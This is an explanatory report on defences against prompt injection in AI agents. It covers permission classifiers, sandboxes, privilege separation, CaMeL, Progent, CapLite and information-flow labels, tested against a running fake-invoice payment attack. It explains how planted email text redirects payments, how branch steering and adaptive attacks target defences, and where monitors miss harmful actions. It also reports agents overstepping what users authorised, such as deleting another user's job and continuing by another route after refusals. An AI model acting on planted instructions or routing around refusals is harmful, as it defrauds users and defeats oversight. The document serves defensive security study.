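Anthropic has responded to approval fatigue by taking most decisions away from the user. It made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the built-in default in Claude Code on every plan.

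The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without going through the classifier. The user can review those edits later. The classifier checks nearly everything else before it happens, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. It is a language model with a long set of instructions, including more than twenty rules on blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company and switching off security logs.

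The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the tool outputs, where planted commands arrive. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the company's passwords to a certain website, and the agent obeys. The classifier never receives the instruction, so it can't be misled by it. It does receive the tool call that would send passwords to an outside address, and the user didn't request that, which is enough reason to block the call.

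The software also removes the agent's explanations of its actions, so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that also received the explanations and tool outputs missed more harmful actions. One that received only the tool calls missed the fewest, but it also blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compares the permission checkers in three products. Qwen Code's checker also works without tool outputs, while the one in OpenAI's Codex reads shortened versions of them and can look things up for itself. The Codex checker therefore has more evidence about an action, but it is exposed to text that an attacker may have written.

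Anthropic acknowledges that withholding tool outputs from the classifier prevents it from determining where the agent got a particular value. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer system. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user never specified that job.

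The office assistant's user never specifies an account number either. A classifier of this kind would receive only the request to pay the invoices due and a payment to some account number, so it couldn't tell the false number from a genuine one.

### Two stages and their errors

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to block an action if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage, which is fast and uses little compute. Any action it flags goes to a second stage, which receives the same information but reasons step by step before deciding.

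Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026. It measured them on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to be helpful had attempted something dangerous that its user hadn't authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
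| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000, but it also allowed some actions that the first stage had correctly stopped. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. One user had asked an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier counted that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. People also find it hard to judge how much a vague request such as "pay whatever is due" permits.

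These figures don't show that the classifier is better than a careful person. Some of the 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so people can catch this kind of mistake. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, but few people do, and the argument for auto mode depends on that.

A blocked agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm causes one retry instead of ending the whole task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands the decision back to the user. Retrying can also go wrong. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. A user who refuses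 a payment may mean "not that amount" or "nothing to that supplier", and most prompts offer a single button for both.

Anthropic has improved the classifier since March. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and sent Anthropic the ones that succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. Auto mode was also the added safeguard for the Claude models in the Trajectory Labs injection test, where no attack got past it.

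### Trying the action out first

A classifier that reads only the command can miss the same things as a person who reads only the command. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

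Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. On 682 tasks where the obvious approach would cause harm, 6.7% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the others. On 102 tasks where the harm lay inside a program that the command started, the harm rates were 7.8% for Caper and at least 35.3% for the others. Each of these 102 tasks also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. Systems that judged the text tended to block both versions or neither.

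This works because software can restore a deleted file from a copy. It can't undo a sent email or a bank transfer that way, so Caper switches the network off. Caper could show that a command would attempt a payment, but not who would receive the money.

### Fewer questions about bigger things

The remaining option is to keep human review but ask users to approve a plan instead of every step, since they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. If the agent reads untrusted content, the review would be more useful after it has read that content. A plan written before the agent opens the emails might be to "pay this week's invoices by bank transfer", and the user would have no reason to object. A list of proposed payments, written after the agent has read the emails but before it sends any money, would let the user check each payment.

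Zhong and colleagues built a similar system for files, YoloFS, which holds back all of an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. During the task, it asks only about access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes were held for the user's final review, where the user would still have to spot them.

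A better approval question also describes the consequence. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with a case similar to the office assistant's. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. The request is wrong only because the agent put the full records in the file several steps earlier.

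Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs. The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. The second design added the exact details, and the third also added the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant ones in a single statement above the buttons, to the effect that the attachment came from the full invoice records and would now go to the auditor. Reviewers could open the evidence for that statement.

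| Design | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but after adjustment the improvement over the full log was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Twenty people per design is too few to tell whether stating the consequence works. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

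Reviewers using the best design still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in this study, even though half of all requests were unsafe, which keeps people alert. Hossain and colleagues expect approving out of habit to become the main danger when unsafe requests are rare. The statement's accuracy also depends on the software that produces it, so they generate it from a record of what the agent did, never from the agent's own account, and recommend marking any gaps in that record.

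The more informative prompts take about twice as long to answer. At 33 seconds each, a hundred would take 55 minutes and five would take less than three, so they are practical only if they appear rarely and at well-chosen moments. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings when they can't. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Yan also proposes that a system turn repeated approvals into a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient, and ask the user to confirm it. Confirming the rule addresses Salerno and colleagues' worry about treating approvals given out of fatigue as a preference.

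For the office assistant, this could mean prompting the user only when a supplier's account number differs from the one in the bank's records of earlier payments. Unlike the account number alone, the message "The last six payments to this supplier went to a different account" gives the user a reason to call and check.

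## How does privilege separation limit the damage when an agent is deceived?

Privilege separation means dividing a system so that the part that reads untrusted content, such as email, cannot take consequential actions. The designer assumes that an email will eventually deceive the model, and restricts what a deceived model can do. Software can enforce these limits without interpreting the email. But an agent with fewer permissions can complete fewer tasks, and the permissions it keeps may be enough for an attack. An assistant that pays invoices must be able to make payments, so an email with a false account number could still trick it into paying an attacker.

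### Least privilege and sandboxes

Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the permissions it needs for its job. An assistant that summarises emails, for example, doesn't need a payment tool. If an assistant pays invoices, the company could ask its bank to limit the assistant's login to existing payees and $5,000 a day. The bank would then refuse a $50,000 transfer to a stranger, whatever the model had read. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid login may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

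A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only the files and connections someone has allowed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends one for an agent that writes Python code to analyse a company's databases. If planted text leads the agent to write harmful code, the sandbox keeps that code away from the company's live systems and from outside servers, but the code can still reveal confidential data in the charts it produces. A sandbox would do less for the office assistant, which has to reach the real bank.

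Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. In another of their examples, a file assistant is only allowed to find and move files, but planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that an agent should never combine: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent collect private data and send it to them. Even loading an image can leak the data, because the image's web address can contain it.

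Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of flaw, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can't do the same for a user who recreates the combination by connecting tools from several vendors.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the third capability to include changing anything, so it also covers an attacker who steals money without stealing data. An agent may have at most two of the three capabilities in a session, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. The office assistant has all three. Meta works through a similar email agent, and its options would look like this for the office:

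| Capability removed | Change to the assistant | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads emails only from known suppliers | An attacker may control a supplier's mailbox |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It works in a test environment | It can't pay real invoices |
| Unsupervised outside actions | It pays only approved accounts, or asks a person first | The amount may be wrong, or the person may approve by habit |

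An agent can also switch capabilities during a session. It might search the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it gains access to internal files. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and acknowledges that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Two models and a controller

Instead of removing a capability from the whole system, a designer can divide the capabilities between two models. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model that has tools but never reads untrusted content, and a quarantined model that reads it but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. An invoice payment would work as follows:

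1. The privileged model reads the user's request and tells the controller to fetch an email. The controller stores the text as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests the account number from `$VAR1`. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores its answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model requests a payment to `$VAR2`. The controller inserts the number when it calls the bank.

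The model that can make payments never reads anything the supplier wrote. The controller may pass on an answer from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", because software can check that the answer contains no command.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that leaks an email to the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker could also plant text in a summary to persuade the user to copy private data to a website.

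Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the privileged model then sends the document there without ever reading the attack. The attacker could change an account number the same way.

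### Patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose six patterns for agents that do less. Each pattern aims to prevent untrusted input from triggering a consequential action after a model has read it.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still change |
|---|---|---|
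| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The choice of action, if the attacker can influence the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | The contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, which a later step combines with the others | The answer about the attacker's own document |
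| Dual model | A privileged model handles the quarantined model's answers only by name | The answers themselves |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before a model writes the reply | The first action, which the model chose from that prompt |

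In plan-then-execute, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss first commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. A planted calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the map-reduce pattern with an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to an accounts department. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve with a convincing false invoice. The pattern therefore stops planted commands from doing anything more, but the accounts department still has to detect the fraud.

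### How CaMeL runs a task

CaMeL, the system that the Google DeepMind researchers described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the last few ideas. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice task, the program might be:

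```
for email in get_emails("this week"):
    bill = quarantined_model("Extract the invoice details", email)
    if bill.is_due:
        pay(bill.payee, bill.amount, bill.account)
```

The privileged model writes this program before anyone opens an email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It records where every value came from, including that `bill.account` came from an email. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy for sending an email, for example, might require the user's approval unless the recipient is trusted.

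CaMeL guarantees that untrusted content can't add a tool call to the program, even if the quarantined model follows every planted command, because the interpreter runs only what the privileged model wrote. CaMeL's policies determine whether a harmful value can reach a permitted call.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's published results with OpenAI's o3 model. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it is designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

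CaMeL isn't designed to stop planted text that only makes a summary misleading. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two ways for private data to leak indirectly, one of which relies on an attacker triggering an error in the program.

### The two invoices in CaMeL

In the planted-command version, the quarantined model reads an order to transfer money to another account. It has no tools, so it can't make the transfer. A command to forward the mailbox or change a password would fail completely, because the program contains no such step. But the program does contain a payment step, and the planted text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number as the supplier's, which would redirect the payment to the attacker.

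In the false-account version, the quarantined model correctly extracts the account number printed on the invoice, and the interpreter passes it to the bank. The program also loops over every email, so an attacker who sends five false invoices could receive five payments.

A policy can stop both attacks by requiring the account number to come from a source the company trusts. The program would take only the supplier's name and the amount from the email, and look up the account in the company's supplier list. An attacker could still cause an overpayment, but the money would go to a real supplier, who could return it. If the policy lets the user approve an unlisted account, the company is relying on human review again.

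### Steering between permitted branches

Programs often contain branches, and untrusted content can affect which one runs. Suppose the privileged model writes a program that asks the user when an email announces new bank details, and pays automatically otherwise. An attacker can change the account number without announcing it, or plant text that makes the quarantined model report no change. The program then pays without asking the user, even though it runs only steps the privileged model wrote.

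*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a fake button can send a program down a dangerous but valid path. The paper calls this branch steering and tests redundant checks as a partial remedy. The problem persists when several agents work together. The design in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) keeps untrusted data out of the instructions that one agent sends to another's planner, but the data can still determine which of two prepared instructions the first agent sends.

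In the system from *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), a model plans the program before the agent has looked at its environment, and assigns each branch the tools, destinations and values it may use. Separate software then checks outgoing requests against the limits for the branch in use. If the automatic payment branch can reach only listed accounts, an attacker gains little by steering the program into it. A planner can't foresee every situation, so the system generates five plans and merges them into one program with more branches.

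### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to each tool call without changing the agent's own loop. A policy is a list of rules about tools and their inputs, such as "allow Slack messages to Alice". Ordinary code checks every call and blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request. In one example, the user wants the agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack. The agent now needs more tools, so the model proposes a wider policy.

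An attacker would also like a wider policy, so Progent treats widening and narrowing differently. Write $A(P)$ for the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which means that it allows nothing the old one didn't. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, looks for a call that $P'$ allows and $P$ blocks. If it finds one, the change needs approval. When planted text later tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, no rule allows it, and the attacker can't add one without triggering that check.

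With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while preserving utility. In this test, the software automatically approved every policy change that widened the agent's permissions, to simulate a careless user. The first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of policy changes widened permissions, so a user would face few prompts. When a person reviewed the first policy and each widening change, attack success fell to zero.

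Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as the invoice with the false account number. The request to pay invoices names no accounts, so the first policy might allow payments to any account. After the agent reads the false invoice, the model could sensibly propose limiting payments to the account number on it. Because this change narrows the policy, it would take effect automatically, and the policy would then allow payments only to the thief.

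### An adaptive test

Progent and CaMeL are out-of-band defences, which enforce rules outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the headline results for both defences come mostly from fixed attacks, the same kind of test that had made many detectors look secure. In June 2026, these researchers published an adaptive test of Progent. In the same month, *AutoDojo* reported that its adapted attacks had only limited success against four defences of this general type.

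The researchers tried to get the model that updates the policy to add permission for a harmful action by describing the action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. The agent and the policy writer both used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers tested eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo areas and averaged the results over three runs.

| | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
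|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: attack success | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack: attack success | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar: attack success | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but that attack was probably weak, because it did worse than a fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey it. They didn't try an automated search for better wording, or an attack that uses only permitted tools. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task as the undefended agent.

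Their deeper concern is where the rules come from. Since the 1970s, security engineers have wanted the component that enforces a policy to check every action, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Progent's checking code can meet that standard, but a language model writes the policy it enforces, and nobody can verify in advance how that model will respond to planted text.

### CapLite and small models

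In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) measured how much this matters for models small enough to run on a company's own computers. They ran several defences on 15 open models, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model acted as the agent and wrote whatever program or policy the defence required. The table gives averages on AgentDojo with a fixed attack.

| Defence | Attack success | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Tokens per task |
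|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0.0% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

A model's mistakes have different effects in the two older systems, Progent and CaMeL. A bad Progent policy can let an attack through, which happened with 14 of the 15 models. A bad CaMeL program usually fails to run, so the task isn't completed but the user loses no money. One model produced no working program in 68% of cases. CaMeL's good results with o3 therefore don't carry over to models like these.

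Larger models didn't write better Progent policies. Without a defence, 63 of 929 attacks succeeded against the smallest Qwen3 model and 278 against the largest, so the larger model was much easier to hijack. With Progent, the numbers fell to 28 and 132, a reduction of a little over half for both models.

CapLite avoids the problem by not letting a model write any rules. Fixed code sorts tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions, so "get" marks a tool that reads and "pay" marks one that acts. It also identifies the inputs that determine whom or what an action affects, such as recipients, amounts and web addresses. Before reading any outside content, the model lists the actions it will take, and it can't add to the list later. Before each action, the code checks that each of these inputs appears in the user's request. If one doesn't, the software asks the user to confirm it.

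None of the 13,935 attack attempts succeeded, as expected from the design. This count excludes one attacker goal that CapLite doesn't prevent, which required only a misleading sentence in the agent's answer. Xu and colleagues also tried attacks written against their own design. In 104 attempts, all unsuccessful, they planted a record that matched the user's description of what the user wanted.

CapLite completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent when there was no attack. In 43% of its failures, the model's initial list lacked an action that the task needed. Another 8–12% of failures occurred because nobody in the test answered questions put to the user. Removing the check on inputs raised utility by 5.6 percentage points on a subset of eight models, but then 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

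CapLite is poorly suited to the invoice task. The instruction "Pay the invoices that are due" contains no account numbers or amounts, so every payment would need confirmation, whether the invoice was genuine or fake. The model would also have to set the number of payments before it could check how many invoices had arrived. CapLite would work much better for "Pay Hill Supplies $4,200 to account 20481937", but the user would first have to find the payee, amount and account number, which is most of the task.

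### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL loses little utility on AgentDojo partly because few of the benchmark's tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Li and colleagues count only 6 of 97. In other tasks, the agent can plan every step in advance, such as reading a bill and then paying it, without knowing what the bill contains. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defence that can revise its plan during a task, reports that CaMeL completed none of those six tasks and DRIFT completed 17.8%.

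Every task in Li and colleagues' own benchmark, AgentDyn, requires a change of plan. The table gives utility when there was no attack.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 11.7% |

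CaMeL's program can't include a step that only becomes necessary later, such as fetching a login code from an email. Progent can add permissions, but its policy writer made mistakes when there were many tools, and these accumulated over long tasks until the policy blocked almost everything useful. The agents in this test had instructions not to ask the user for confirmation, so the results don't show how well these defences would work if a person could approve extra steps.

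A model trained to resist prompt injection loses less utility on such tasks but does not guarantee security. Meta SecAlign completed 55.0% of the AgentDyn tasks, and fixed attacks succeeded against it 9.0% of the time.

Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for out-of-band defences. Their example is a request to read an email and add it to the calendar if it is a meeting invitation. A program can include that branch in advance, but the email's sender then controls whether it runs. If the user asks the agent to do whatever the email requires, no list of permitted actions written beforehand can cover every possible request and still be narrow. Existing systems usually ask the user to approve the action, with the usual weaknesses of approval prompts.

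The office assistant's task is more predictable, since nearly every invoice leads to a payment. A fixed program would fail only on the exceptions, such as a supplier who accepts payment only through a website, and the user could handle those personally.

### Who writes the policies

Every system described here except CapLite needs a person or a model to write rules for the task. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain security policies. Willison doubts that ordinary people will manage this, since he still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's permission system after two decades around application security. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because each area would have needed extensive policies.

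Users and developers also get different levels of protection. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed research systems and commercial products and found that users mostly write rules in ordinary language, which the model is trusted to follow. Developers write configuration files or code, which separate software can enforce exactly. A business owner who types "never pay a new account without asking me" may therefore have nothing but the model to enforce that rule. In 11 of the 14 policy layers the review found in commercial products, the rules were fixed before deployment, so they become outdated as agents gain new tools.

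A model could translate the owner's sentence into enforceable code, but it can make mistakes that are hard to notice. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested policies that a model wrote in a single pass, and 62.5% of those meant to forbid something were wrong. Some of these passed every automatic check for valid code but contained no active rule against the action they were meant to forbid.

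A more careful process for writing policies seems to help. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) had one model component write policies and another criticise them, working from prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents. On a medical benchmark, the resulting policies covered substantially more of the written rules than earlier hand-coded ones. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts the policy, and the system deploys it only if a solver finds no gaps or conflicts with requirements set in advance. The solver can't check whether those requirements are the right ones, so if nobody specified that account numbers must come from the supplier list, a policy that accepts them from emails would pass.

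For the office assistant, a person could write the most important rule in one line: pay only accounts on the supplier list. The agent must not be able to add an account to that list on instructions from an email. The software also has to track whether each number it sends to the bank came from the list or from an email.

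## How do trust labels on data sources work, and where do they fail?

A trust label records where a piece of data came from and therefore what it may influence. Software can use these labels to tell an account number on the supplier list from one in an email. Information-flow control is a set of rules, enforced outside the model, that keeps the labels attached as the agent copies, combines and summarises data, and blocks the data from influencing anything its label doesn't allow. These rules can stop both versions of the tampered invoice without anyone recognising an attack. But someone has to assign the right label at the start, and an agent that reads a lot of untrusted text can soon lose permission to do anything useful.

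### How labels combine

A confidentiality label on a piece of data records who may read it, and an integrity label records how far to trust it. Dorothy Denning published the standard mathematics of these labels in 1976. Kenneth Biba's 1977 report on integrity has two rules, which Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents. An agent that reads less trusted data drops to that data's trust level, and it can't then change anything above that level. An agent that reads a stranger's email can therefore no longer make a payment.

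Let $I(x)$ be 1 if data $x$ is trusted and 0 if it isn't, and let $S(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is secret and 0 if it is public. If the agent produces $z$ from the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

$$I(z) = \min_i I(x_i), \qquad S(z) = \max_i S(x_i).$$

When an agent combines labelled data, the result takes the lowest integrity and the highest secrecy of its inputs. A summary of nine trusted emails and one untrusted email is labelled untrusted, even if the model ignored the untrusted one. The rule is this strict because software can't reliably determine which inputs influenced a model's output.

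More detailed confidentiality labels list who may read each text. When texts are combined, only readers on every text's list may read the result. If the company and Hill Supplies may read one email, and the company and a rival supplier may read another, only the company may read a summary of both.

In the invoice task, the user's request and the supplier list have integrity 1, and the emails have integrity 0. The payment tool accepts only account numbers with integrity 1. If the agent copies a number from an email, the software blocks the payment, whether the email contained a planted command or just a false account number.

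To make a genuine payment, the agent should take the account number from the supplier list, but it learns which supplier to look up from the email. A strict application of the formula gives that number an integrity of $\min(1, 0) = 0$, so the software would refuse genuine payments too. The designer has to make an exception, on the grounds that the email can only choose among accounts the company has already approved. With 40 suppliers on the list, a false email could at worst send the money to the wrong one. The amount also comes from the email, so the policy has to accept an untrusted amount, perhaps up to a limit.

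### FIDES, step by step

At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built these rules into an agent called FIDES. CaMeL tags the values in a program that a model has written in advance, whereas FIDES lets the model choose each step after the earlier results arrive. It works as follows:

1. Each tool labels the fields of its results. An email's date may be trusted while its body is untrusted, and its permitted readers are the sender and recipients.
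2. The software also keeps a label for the context window, which starts as trusted and public. If a field would make that label stricter, the software hides the field in a variable, as in the dual-model pattern. The main model reads the other fields as usual.
3. The main model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The designer can restrict the answer to yes or no, or to an item from a list. The main model can also open the whole variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label.
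4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. A payment might require a trusted context and a trusted account number. An outgoing message might require that every recipient be a permitted reader.

The label on a restricted answer also records how little information the answer can contain, so a policy can accept a "yes" drawn from an untrusted email. For example, the office assistant could ask which supplier sent an invoice and accept only names on the supplier list.

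With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a plain agent carried out 152 injections by Costa and colleagues' own count. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. The attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers labelled every field the attacks use as untrusted, so the result shows what the rules do when the labels are right.

The checks were expensive, though. The table gives utility when there was no attack.

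| AgentDojo area | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In the paper's headline result, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks. Average utility across the four areas fell from about 84% without protection to 50% with it. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the software blocks the payment, as Costa and colleagues intended.

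Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With the checks off, FIDES completed 23.7% fewer tasks than the plain agent when both used GPT-4o, but only 6.3% fewer when both used OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The tested version left out the software that enforces restricted answers, so the results don't measure how well that feature works. Each question to the quarantined model adds a step, and Costa and colleagues hadn't tried to make the system efficient.

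FIDES tracks where data goes but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If an assistant books a courier only when a confidential contract has been signed, the courier company can learn from the booking that it was signed, without receiving any of the contract's text.

### Label creep

In a simple system, the label on the context can only become stricter, so one untrusted page can restrict the agent for the rest of the session. Security researchers call this label creep. It explains most of the plain agent's fall from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks. If one in ten items is untrusted, an agent that reads 20 items has a 12% chance of finishing with a trusted context ($0.9^{20}$). Confidentiality labels creep too, because each private document can shorten the list of people the agent may write to.

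Variables slow this down, provided the model doesn't open them needlessly. In FIDES it sometimes does, because it isn't given the policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model the policy and instructs it to justify opening a variable. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. On the WASP tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, because it could do those tasks without reading text written by strangers.

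Another way to limit label creep is to find a smaller set of inputs that gives a similar answer, then generate the answer again from those inputs alone. Costa and colleagues mention this method but don't use it.

Labels also have to persist when data is stored. If the assistant's March note of a false account number had kept its label, the June payment would have failed the check. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built such a system, *Flowsh*, for agents that type commands to an operating system. Flowsh saves labels with files, so they last from one session to the next. It also observes which files a command opens, so unopened files don't affect the label. It holds back forbidden file changes until the user decides, and blocks forbidden network requests before they leave the computer.

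Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office-type tasks, Flowsh cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it cut approvals by a factor of 22.5, but its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of the attacks succeeded, even when the researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output after an injection.

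### Raising trust again

An agent that has to act on untrusted text needs some way to raise the text's trust label, and an attacker can target whichever method the designer chooses.

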